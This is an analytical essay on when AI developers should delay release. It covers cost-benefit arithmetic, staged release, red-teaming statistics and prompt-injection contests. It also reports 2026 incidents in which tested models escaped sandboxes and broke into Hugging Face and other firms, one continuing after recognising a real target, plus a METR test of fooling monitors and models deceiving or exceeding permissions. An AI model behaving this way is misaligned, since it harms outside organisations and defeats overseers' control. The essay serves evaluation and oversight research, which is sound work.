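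In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, commented on OpenAI's decision that month to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a vehicle whose brakes it knows sometimes fail, and he saw no reason to ask the same about an AI agent. He is right about that case, where OpenAI had found the fault. It is harder to decide how long a developer should keep looking for faults when it hasn't found any.

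### What is a delay worth?

A small calculation helps with that question. All the numbers in it are invented, and you can think of them as millions of dollars.

A developer can release a finished model today or test it for a few more weeks. The model has a serious flaw with probability *f*. Testing would find such a flaw with probability *d*, and the developer would then fix it. A flawed model that is released and never corrected does harm *L*. Fixing it after release would avert a share *r* of that harm, leaving *L* × (1 − *r*). The delay causes a loss *D*, mostly because people receive the model's benefits later.

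Releasing today therefore does expected harm of *f* × *L* × (1 − *r*). Testing removes a fraction *d* of it, so the delay is worth its cost when

*f* × *d* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *D*

Suppose *f* is 0.1, *d* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and *D* is 2. For a hosted model, *r* might be 0.8 because a fix comes quickly and reaches everyone. Testing then saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 × 0.2 = 1, which is less than *D*, so the developer should release the model without waiting. If the developer publishes the weights, *r* is 0 because it can't correct other people's copies. Testing then saves 5, so the developer should test before release.

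| Assumption changed | Saved by testing, hosted | Saved by testing, weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 |
| Flaw half as likely (*f* = 0.05) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Test finds one flaw in ten (*d* = 0.1) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Harm ten times as great (*L* = 1,000) | 10 | 50 |

Testing is worthwhile wherever the figure is above 2. A poor test isn't worth waiting for even when the weights are released, and a perfect one (*d* = 1) would only just break even for the hosted model. The factors multiply, so doubling any of them doubles the result, but two sensible people might disagree by a factor of two or three about *d* and by a factor of a thousand about *L*. Whoever is more worried about catastrophe will therefore nearly always favour testing, however the other numbers are settled.

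The share *r* matters almost as much and is easy to get wrong. With these numbers, the answer for the hosted model reverses if *r* drops below 0.6, which a leak could cause. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, planning to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. If there is a one in four chance of a leak before the fix, the average *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the developer breaks even.

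The value of *r* also depends on the kind of harm. It may be about 0.8 for a hosted model that gives bad tax advice, but close to 0 for one that has explained to somebody how to make a pathogen. The developer can patch either model but can't take back the explanation, so "we can always patch it" is a good argument only in the first case.

The decision also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose the developer of the downloadable model expects to pay for only 30% of any harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, but bears the whole cost of the delay. Delaying would save the developer 1.5, compared with 5 for everyone together, so it releases the model without waiting. This is the complaint about private profit and public cost, and better tests would do little to address it.

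Supporters of early release can object that the formula leaves out what a developer learns from public use that makes its next model safer. They could fairly add that to *D*. They could also lower *L* if a rival is about to publish something similar, as OpenAI did in effect in 2019 when it counted likely replication among its reasons for releasing a larger GPT-2. Someone who thinks it is wrong to experiment on people without their consent will not be persuaded by a result that favours release.

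### Releasing in stages

A developer can test a model and then release it gradually, starting with a small group, watching what happens, and giving more people access if nothing goes badly wrong. Gradual release exposes fewer people while the developer knows least about the model, and real use can still reveal what the tests missed.

To continue with the invented numbers, suppose the developer of the hosted model skips the extra testing and first releases the model to 1% of its users. Suppose also that these users find half of all serious flaws, that harm is proportional to the number of users, and that the loss from the delay is only 0.5 because the people who need the model most already have it.

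| Plan for the hosted model | Cost of delay | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone today | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Test first, then release | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Release to 1% first | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.52 |

Staged release does better than both of the other plans here, but its advantage depends on how many flaws the early users find. If they find a quarter of the flaws instead of half, the total rises to 2.02, and staging is no better than releasing to everyone at once.

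The assumption that harm grows with the number of users holds for bad advice but not for attacks that one person can carry out, since a single criminal among the first 1% of users may be enough. To reduce the risk of such attacks, developers choose early users based on who they are. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, after delaying parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards. The model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Other safeguards still had to catch the remaining 8.5%. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI then gave access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The company admitted that its checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security.

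Trustworthy testers don't represent the public well. A power company's security team will find out whether the model is useful and whether it oversteps its instructions, but it has little reason to use the model as a thief would. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly to reveal a wider range of uses. Such a board would also help testers who fear that the developer will cut them off if they report something unflattering.

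Staged release also requires time between stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to open the ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra to paying customers within days of giving it to a first set of organisations. That gap is long enough to notice a crash or an obvious jailbreak, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

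The developer also has to be willing to stop, as OpenAI did in late September when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but it "didn't quite meet the bar", OpenAI's head of safety systems said in a statement quoted by Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The problems included deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The version number suggests a minor update, so small updates are not necessarily safe. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a newer model.

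In the Science Media Centre collection, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not rest on a company's voluntary process alone. OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and decided that the model did not meet it. It could have decided otherwise, leaving outsiders to find the problem after release.

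## What can red-teaming show, and what can it not?

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on *d*, the chance that testing finds a serious flaw. Nobody knows *d* for a real model, but red-teaming is one of the main ways to raise it.

### How an exercise runs

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise begin by deciding who the attacker is and what harm the attacker wants to cause. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition on Gray Swan's platform that was unusually precise about this. The attacker controlled one piece of text, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using other software) would come across while working. In one scenario, the agent was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker had to make it mark an important deadline as read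 and leave the deadline out of its summary. The attack counted only if the agent's answer gave the user no hint that anything had gone wrong.

Other organisers don't specify a threat. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) asked testers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested a few topics. Open instructions let testers find problems the organisers didn't expect, but also let them drift towards whatever is easiest.

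Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much a red team's instructions affect whether its attacks succeed. They took the instructions from five real exercises, had a language model rewrite them into 45 versions, and gave each version to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Naming a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and switching to a different target model changed them by about 1.31. So if a red team reports few failures of some kind, the model may be robust, or the instructions may have directed the testers to other kinds. Human testers might respond to instructions differently from this automated attacker.

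The organisers then recruit testers and decide what access to give them. On Gray Swan's public platform, people attack models with their safeguards on. The company also runs private exercises for vetted testers who sign non-disclosure agreements, sometimes on models without safeguards, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

Testers must then decide which attempts succeeded, and this is hard to do reliably. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight automated judges from published research scored 1,040 answers that two older Llama models had given under attack. One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand and counted 4.2% of the first model's answers and 5.0% of the second's as successful attacks, while the automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A moderation tool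 from OpenAI made the second model look twice as vulnerable as the first, largely because it had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs as successful attacks. All eight judges agreed on 928 answers, but the 112 disputed ones were enough to change which model looked safer, because the researcher had found only 48 successes in total.

Finally, the developer fixes what it can, by retraining the model or adjusting its classifiers, and tests again. SecureBio retested GPT-6.2 Astra in this way. Rerunning the old attacks isn't enough, because a fix may block the known prompts and leave the underlying weakness in place. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have easily got past defences whose reported failure rate was 0%.

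### Experts, crowds and machines

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six early exercises and found that developers had used three kinds of team. Some chose experts, for example in national security or healthcare, and gave them plenty of time and sometimes a model without safeguards. Others hired crowds, whose members spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and mostly attacked where it was easy to succeed, so the harder risks could go untested. A developer could also use another language model to attack, which produces far more attempts, but these are useful only if the automated judge can detect the harm.

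Ganguli and colleagues describe Anthropic's crowd exercise in unusual detail. In it, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, each in four versions with different protection. The testers didn't know which model they were talking to. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

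Only the models trained with human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer, became harder to break as they grew larger. The hardest to break was generally a version that wrote 16 answers and showed only the two least harmful, but this was largely because it dodged questions. Anthropic also tested a simple protection, a prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. It had looked effective in earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts, but it made no clear difference against people trying to cause trouble. Red-teaming revealed a weakness that the fixed test had missed, which is one of the better arguments for doing it.

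The crowd also had weaknesses. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid most of them by the task, and some repeatedly filled in the same template. Nobody asked the models for harmful code, although the models had learned some programming from their training data. Anthropic's staff also found a type of successful attack that the crowd had missed. Three reviewers checked 1,000 of the conversations, and agreement about which attacks had succeeded was only poor to fair.

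Researchers at DeepMind automated red-teaming in 2022, partly with Tay in mind. Their paper, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), opens with Microsoft's admission that it had made a "critical oversight" with Tay. They had one language model write half a million questions, put these to a chatbot, and used a third model to flag offensive replies. It flagged 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. When they trained the questioner to provoke offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. The questioner had found one weakness and kept returning to it, so its questions became less varied.

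Perez and colleagues also compared the machine's questions with questions that paid human attackers had written for an earlier project. The human questions were themselves offensive in 36% of cases, compared with at most 19% for the machine's, which suggests that the people and the machine were finding different faults. Research has since moved heavily towards automation. Feffer and colleagues' 2026 review covered 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated.

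### The large public contests

A contest with prize money combines the size of a crowd with some of the skill of experts. The organisers of one contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, called it the largest public red-teaming competition to date. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour the organisers targeted.

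The organisers then picked strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one try per behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the 44 behaviours. With ten tries, most models failed on nearly all of them. These attacks had already worked before, so an attacker starting from nothing would do worse.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe drew 464 people, who made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. But participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The same 8,648 successes are 12.8% of submissions.

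CAISI, which helped to analyse the results, argues that such contests give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real attackers. The rates themselves need to be interpreted with more care. Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker usually lacks, but they had only one turn to cause it.

| Exercise | Testers | Attempts | Success rate | Judge |
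|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 crowdworkers | 38,961 | About 35% | The testers themselves |
| Perez and colleagues | A language model | 500,000 | 3.7% | A classifier |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 people | 1.8 million | 3.4% | AI, with human appeals |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 people | 271,588 | 3.2% | Software checks and AI |

Three of these rates are close together only by coincidence. The exercises used different models, looked for different harms, and might have defined success differently.

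Gray Swan launched its largest contest yet in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the contests began in September 2024, clever testers could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Developers have since made their models substantially more robust. Attacks now require more technical skill than they did when the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are both able and willing to make them. If testers find fewer failures in a future contest, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop is due to more robust models and how much to having fewer skilled testers.

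### What a clean result proves

If a red team makes *n* independent attempts on a model, and each has the same probability *p* of causing a failure, the probability that none causes a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* were large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. To find the largest value that survives, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the term ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So the largest plausible failure rate, called the 95% upper bound, is

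*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If testers see no failures in 10,000 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the model, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the testers would need 300 million conversations without a failure.

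The bound also describes an average over everything the team tried. If the testers spread their 10,000 conversations evenly over 100 topics, each topic gets 100, and the bound for any single topic is 3%.

### What a persistent attacker can do

An attacker needs to succeed only once, and can use a program to send more prompts than most people would type by hand. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the probability that 3,000 independent tries all fail is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

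The two calculations fit together. After 10,000 clean attempts by the red team, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, and at that rate an attacker's chances are as follows:

| Attacker's attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

If a red team fails to break a model, that is decent evidence that casual attackers will fail too, but almost no evidence that an attacker who tries as often as the red team did will fail.

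At the contest's rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would have a 95% chance of breaking Claude Opus 4.5 within about 600 independent tries. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, the same chance would take 34 tries. Claude Opus 4.5 is much better protected, but a determined attacker could get through either model. Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes rose as fast as attempts throughout the contest, so the testers don't seem to have been running out of ideas.

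Researchers disagree about whether one success is enough to count an attack as successful. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) counts a forbidden request as broken if at least one of *N* attempts works, and estimates how often this happens from a small number of trials. *The Great Pretender* (2026) requires every attempt to work. Over five independent attempts, an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of meeting the first standard and a 3% chance of meeting the second. The stricter standard makes sense for measuring how reliable an attack is, but one success is enough when the request is for instructions that would help someone build a weapon.

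### Testers are not typical users

Both calculations assume that the trials use prompts like those the model will receive after release. A pollster gets close to a representative sample by choosing people at random, but red-teamers choose prompts they hope will cause trouble, often many similar ones.

The estimate of 30,000 failures a day is too pessimistic for the topics testers cover, because most people aren't trying to break anything and their conversations should go wrong less often than an attacker's. The calculation gives no bound for anything the testers left out. In a 2026 challenge organised by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, testers took 1.09 hours to succeed in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer (IMDA, 2026). Suppose that 1% of the 100 million daily conversations are in languages nobody tested, and that one in 100 of those goes wrong. There would then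 be 10,000 failures a day that testers could not have predicted from 10,000 clean conversations in English.

Repetition weakens the evidence further. If a red team's 10,000 attempts are 100 ideas with 100 small variations each, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, then *n* is effectively 100 and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. When crowdworkers in Anthropic's exercise reused templates, the extra attacks added little evidence.

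A success rate of 1 in 1,000 may overstate or understate a persistent attacker's chances. The one success might come from a single request that always works, in which case repeating any of the other 999 would fail. A developer that hosts the model might also notice 3,000 attempts and close the account. But attackers learn from their failures and from each other, and an average rate can hide large differences in skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task and only about 34% solved the final one.

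An average success rate can understate the risk from a skilled attacker. If 100 testers make the same number of attempts, and one succeeds a tenth of the time while the others never do, the average success rate is one in 1,000. That average suggests an attacker needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, but the skilled tester needs only 29.

A developer can't use a clean red-team result to estimate how many failures the public will see. Perez and colleagues claim only that if no test case causes harm, that is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". To learn how often ordinary users run into a failure, a developer needs a random sample of ordinary conversations, which mostly exist only after release. Even from a perfect sample, the developer would learn little about attackers.

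### Is it security theatre?

In 2024, after a US executive order on AI had mentioned red-teaming eight times, Feffer and colleagues raised the charge that red-teaming was security theatre, meaning protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers and found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what resources the imagined attacker had.

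There was also no standard for what a developer had to report, so a company could truthfully say it had red-teamed its model and leave the public knowing little more than before. Specific examples of harmful output were published for only three of the six exercises, and the full cost wasn't disclosed for any of them. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the problems had been fixed.

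Feffer and colleagues objected specifically to presenting red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk. They acknowledged that in all six cases it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that the practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models and is only a small part of the tools that safety requires.

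*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red-teaming. It describes attacks on complete products, as a real attacker would meet them, and sets out a common scheme for describing each threat. This answers the complaint about vagueness well, at least for Microsoft, but it doesn't answer the complaint about reassurance, because even careful testers can make only a limited number of attempts and have a limited number of ideas.

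The critics are right that "we red-teamed it" should reassure nobody, but the work can still be useful. A failure that other people can reproduce is a fact about the model, however the finder defined red-teaming. OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 Astra before release because of what SecureBio found. The observation that no exercise had stopped a release is also out of date now that OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although the reported problems there were not jailbreaks.

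Reporting has improved in places. Dziemian and colleagues published the numbers of people, attempts and submissions in their contest, the standard for success, and the main reasons to distrust the success rates. They also released the test environment, but shared most of the successful attacks only with the developers concerned and with AISI and CAISI. Outsiders can use the published material to check a fair amount of the work.

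Research papers are less consistent in what they report. Of the 76 that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five had developed their own. These papers came from academic venues, so they may not be representative of developers' own reports. In Feffer and colleagues' 2026 review, some teams had published their full instructions, some had withheld them to prevent misuse, and others had mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Neither review measured the change since 2024.

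Fear of misuse is a fair reason to keep an attack secret, but not to leave out other details of the testing. Feffer and colleagues suggest that teams that can't publish their instructions to testers should at least describe them, including which risks the instructions named and whether they defined harm. A developer can also report how many attempts its testers made and in which languages. If it reports only the hours or months they spent, readers can't calculate even the 3/*n* bound.

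## How controlled are controlled tests, and do they come early enough?

OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra while the model was still on the company's own servers, as advocates of pre-release testing want. They assume that a model can't hurt outsiders during a test and that the danger begins when the public gets access. Events in the summer of 2026 gave reason to doubt both assumptions.

That July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models in an isolated environment. The models got out and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this and did not know about it for more than a week.

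### Who noticed

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, which it contained and described publicly on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its models' activity. On 20 July, nine days after the models had first got into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI connected them to the break-in. It said so publicly on 21 July.

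OpenAI could have known much earlier. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July hadn't understood its significance. OpenAI also had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, which it used on most of its staff's coding agents but not on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

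OpenAI was watching everyday office work more closely than a test in which it had loosened the models' safeguards and asked them to hack. Testers have to loosen safeguards to measure ability, but doing so can make the test more dangerous than the product. OpenAI later found that, in the same kind of test, a model could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it had the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT.

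OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack and said OpenAI's own security team had discovered the activity. That was true, but the statement left out the dates. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, complained on 27 July that the company still hadn't said when it first knew. OpenAI gave the dates on 26 August in a 37-page report, released alongside a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research. Forlini noted that OpenAI had still not published the prompt it gave the models. Five weeks seems reasonable for an investigation of this size, and OpenAI disclosed the missed warnings from May even though they reflect badly on it.

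OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. Bailey pointed out that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required OpenAI to report it. California's law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it exempts the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI asked the state in August to tighten this law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

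OpenAI deactivated the research model that had done most of the damage and paused some training. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning (training that rewards it for completing tasks) or in a test. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

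### Anthropic, Meta and a government tester

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs for cases where models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that in six of those runs Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

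The runs took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic argued that this made its case quite different from OpenAI's, where the models had forced their way out, and closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The distinction is fair up to a point, but one of the Claude models recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its models' reasoning and recklessness as well as its own security.

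Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though it could easily have blamed Irregular. That was a better response than most of the developers who blamed hostile users gave.

Anthropic had missed the break-ins because it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests had run. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review about 40% of the transcripts, and it would still have learned of the break-ins only after they happened.

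Meta disclosed a similar incident on 6 August. Irregular's spokesperson told Reuters that it was the "exact same" test-environment problem that Anthropic had reported, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). One contractor's mistake had exposed outsiders to two developers' models. AISI also had an incident, after it deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test.

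| Developer of the model | Where the test ran | How the incident became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face reported a break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its models |
| Anthropic | Irregular's environment | Anthropic searched its old records |
| Meta | Irregular's environment | The press reported it and Meta confirmed it |
| Anthropic | AISI's tests | AISI reported it |

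These incidents add a cost to the calculation of whether testing is worth a delay. If the test itself does expected harm *T*, testing first is worthwhile only when

*f* × *d* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *D* + *T*

In the invented example of the model with downloadable weights, testing saved 5 and the delay took away 2, so skipping the test would be better only if *T* exceeded 3. But a developer that skipped the test would unknowingly release to the public a model that can break into other companies, so it makes more sense to reduce *T*.

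Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules. Testers must normally isolate the test environment from the internet, check that isolation before every test, and monitor the model in real time so they can stop it if it goes beyond the test's limits. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because models given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. They should tell the model not to use the internet rather than tell it that there is no internet, which may be false.

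Ajeya Cotra of METR, who spent six days at OpenAI with colleagues examining the July incident, called relying only on securing test environments a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she said models will be much more capable in six months and, if they still tend to cheat, will look harder for holes. If she is right, more secure test environments give developers time to train models that don't try to get out.

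### Why release comes late

The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release, so no rule about testing before release, however strict, would have applied to it.

Other models do reach the public, but only after the company has used them for some time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that staff widely used its Mythos model late in its development. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a METR chart to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those available to everyone else. Over the seven months from late February to late September 2026, the employees' models were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index, though the length of that period matters more here than the size of the lead.

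Staff also use these models differently from customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a company may let an internal model change its code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, often with fewer safeguards than the public version has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had by then said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. A model that does this work badly or dishonestly could put flaws into its successors' training data or into the research meant to make them safe. Testers who examine a successor just before release would then have to find a fault that the older model introduced months earlier.

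Outsiders can't help much at this stage. Because Meta had put Galactica on a website, Michael Black could show that it invented papers. Nobody outside a company can try its internal models without permission, so there are no complaints from users and no published jailbreaks.

Internal use still has some value, because it works much like the first stage of a staged release if the company monitors it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that companies might be running internal models with fewer safety constraints, but acknowledged that this was speculation. It is no longer speculation, because OpenAI has admitted that it didn't extend its public safeguards to all its internal tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have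 not been deployed".

### METR's look inside four companies

METR had studied this problem before the July incident. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies let METR test the models, told it how they used and monitored them, and privately reported cases of misbehaviour. METR also gave the models eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure.

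METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

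METR based the point about motive on the agents' behavior on hard tasks, where they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

To test the monitoring, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But he planned his attacks in private notes, while a model has to do most of its planning in written reasoning that the monitors can read. The monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do what he did.

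The July incident fits these conclusions closely. OpenAI's models were also overreaching on very hard tasks, and OpenAI identified them within a day or so of starting to investigate. But METR's reassurance depends on an active investigation, and OpenAI didn't begin one until eight days after the models first got into Hugging Face's servers. By then, Hugging Face had already stopped them.

METR argues that outsiders should assess a whole company at regular intervals, and that this is much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing each model at release. A periodic review would cover models the public never sees, and the May report is evidence that such reviews are feasible.

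### Testing before internal use

Drug companies must show regulators their plans before they begin trials, and nuclear plants have inspectors on site. Kwon and Casper cite both to argue that oversight in dangerous industries starts well before a product reaches the public. OpenAI has since moved in this direction on its own by requiring GPT-6 Astra to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it.

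Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on their internal models as well. A developer would publish scores on a few benchmarks for each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. It would also disclose what the models do, how long they work without supervision, and which safeguards apply. Brinton would go further and let developers use only publicly released models for their research. That would close the gap, but it would also give developers a reason to release their strongest models early.

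Even a test before internal use may come too late. OpenAI's research model first got onto the internet in May, during training, before there was a finished version to test. Monitoring therefore has to start when training does, as OpenAI's new rules require for its more capable models.

Developers object, with reason, that all this slows research. OpenAI said in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and in August it reported significant expense and delay. But much of that delay came from stopping to repair things after the incident. Running a monitor it already owned would presumably have cost OpenAI far less than pausing its training. The objection is stronger for a company that takes precautions while its rivals don't, because it may fall behind without making the world any safer. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, senators disagreed about whether slowing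 AI down would hand China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Anthropic has said it would like the whole industry to coordinate its pace in a way that others can verify.

The other objection is that disclosure may expose secrets. A developer that reports how much computing power its internal models use may reveal its research strategy, and one that describes its monitoring in detail may help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues reply that the public needs only summaries, some of them delayed, and that regulators or trusted outsiders can see the rest in confidence. They concede that this won't protect a company from embarrassment if those outsiders dislike what they see.

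The reply seems right about secrecy. Four competitors let METR examine their best internal models and still let it publish its conclusions, though each could have refused.

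## Why should outsiders test, and how independent are they?

Because METR depends on companies' permission, it is reasonable to ask what an outsider can add to a company's own tests, and how much it can still add when the company sets the terms.

### Black swans

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument for looking for failures. "No matter how many instances of white swans we may have observed", he wrote, we can't conclude that all swans are white. But a single black swan shows that they aren't. Popper concluded that scientists should try to refute their theories, and that a theory earns trust by surviving serious attempts.

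A developer's claim that nobody can get its model to explain how to make a nerve agent is like the claim that all swans are white, in that one counterexample refutes it. A working jailbreak would do so even after a million refusals. Popper also required the refuting effect to be reproducible, a condition that people often leave out. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so someone who reports a jailbreak should record the exact prompts, the version of the model and how often the attack worked.

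A tester's motives matter most when the tester reports that nothing is wrong. That result is only as good as the search behind it, and rerunning the same tests won't reveal failures the tester didn't bother to look for. Motives matter little once other people can reproduce a reported failure, because the model fails whether the finder is a rival, a startup seeking publicity or someone with a grudge.

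Popper also described how people protect a theory from contrary evidence. They can add an excuse, change a definition, or question the experimenter's reliability, even calling him a liar. Some of the developers who blamed users or critics for their models' failures did something similar.

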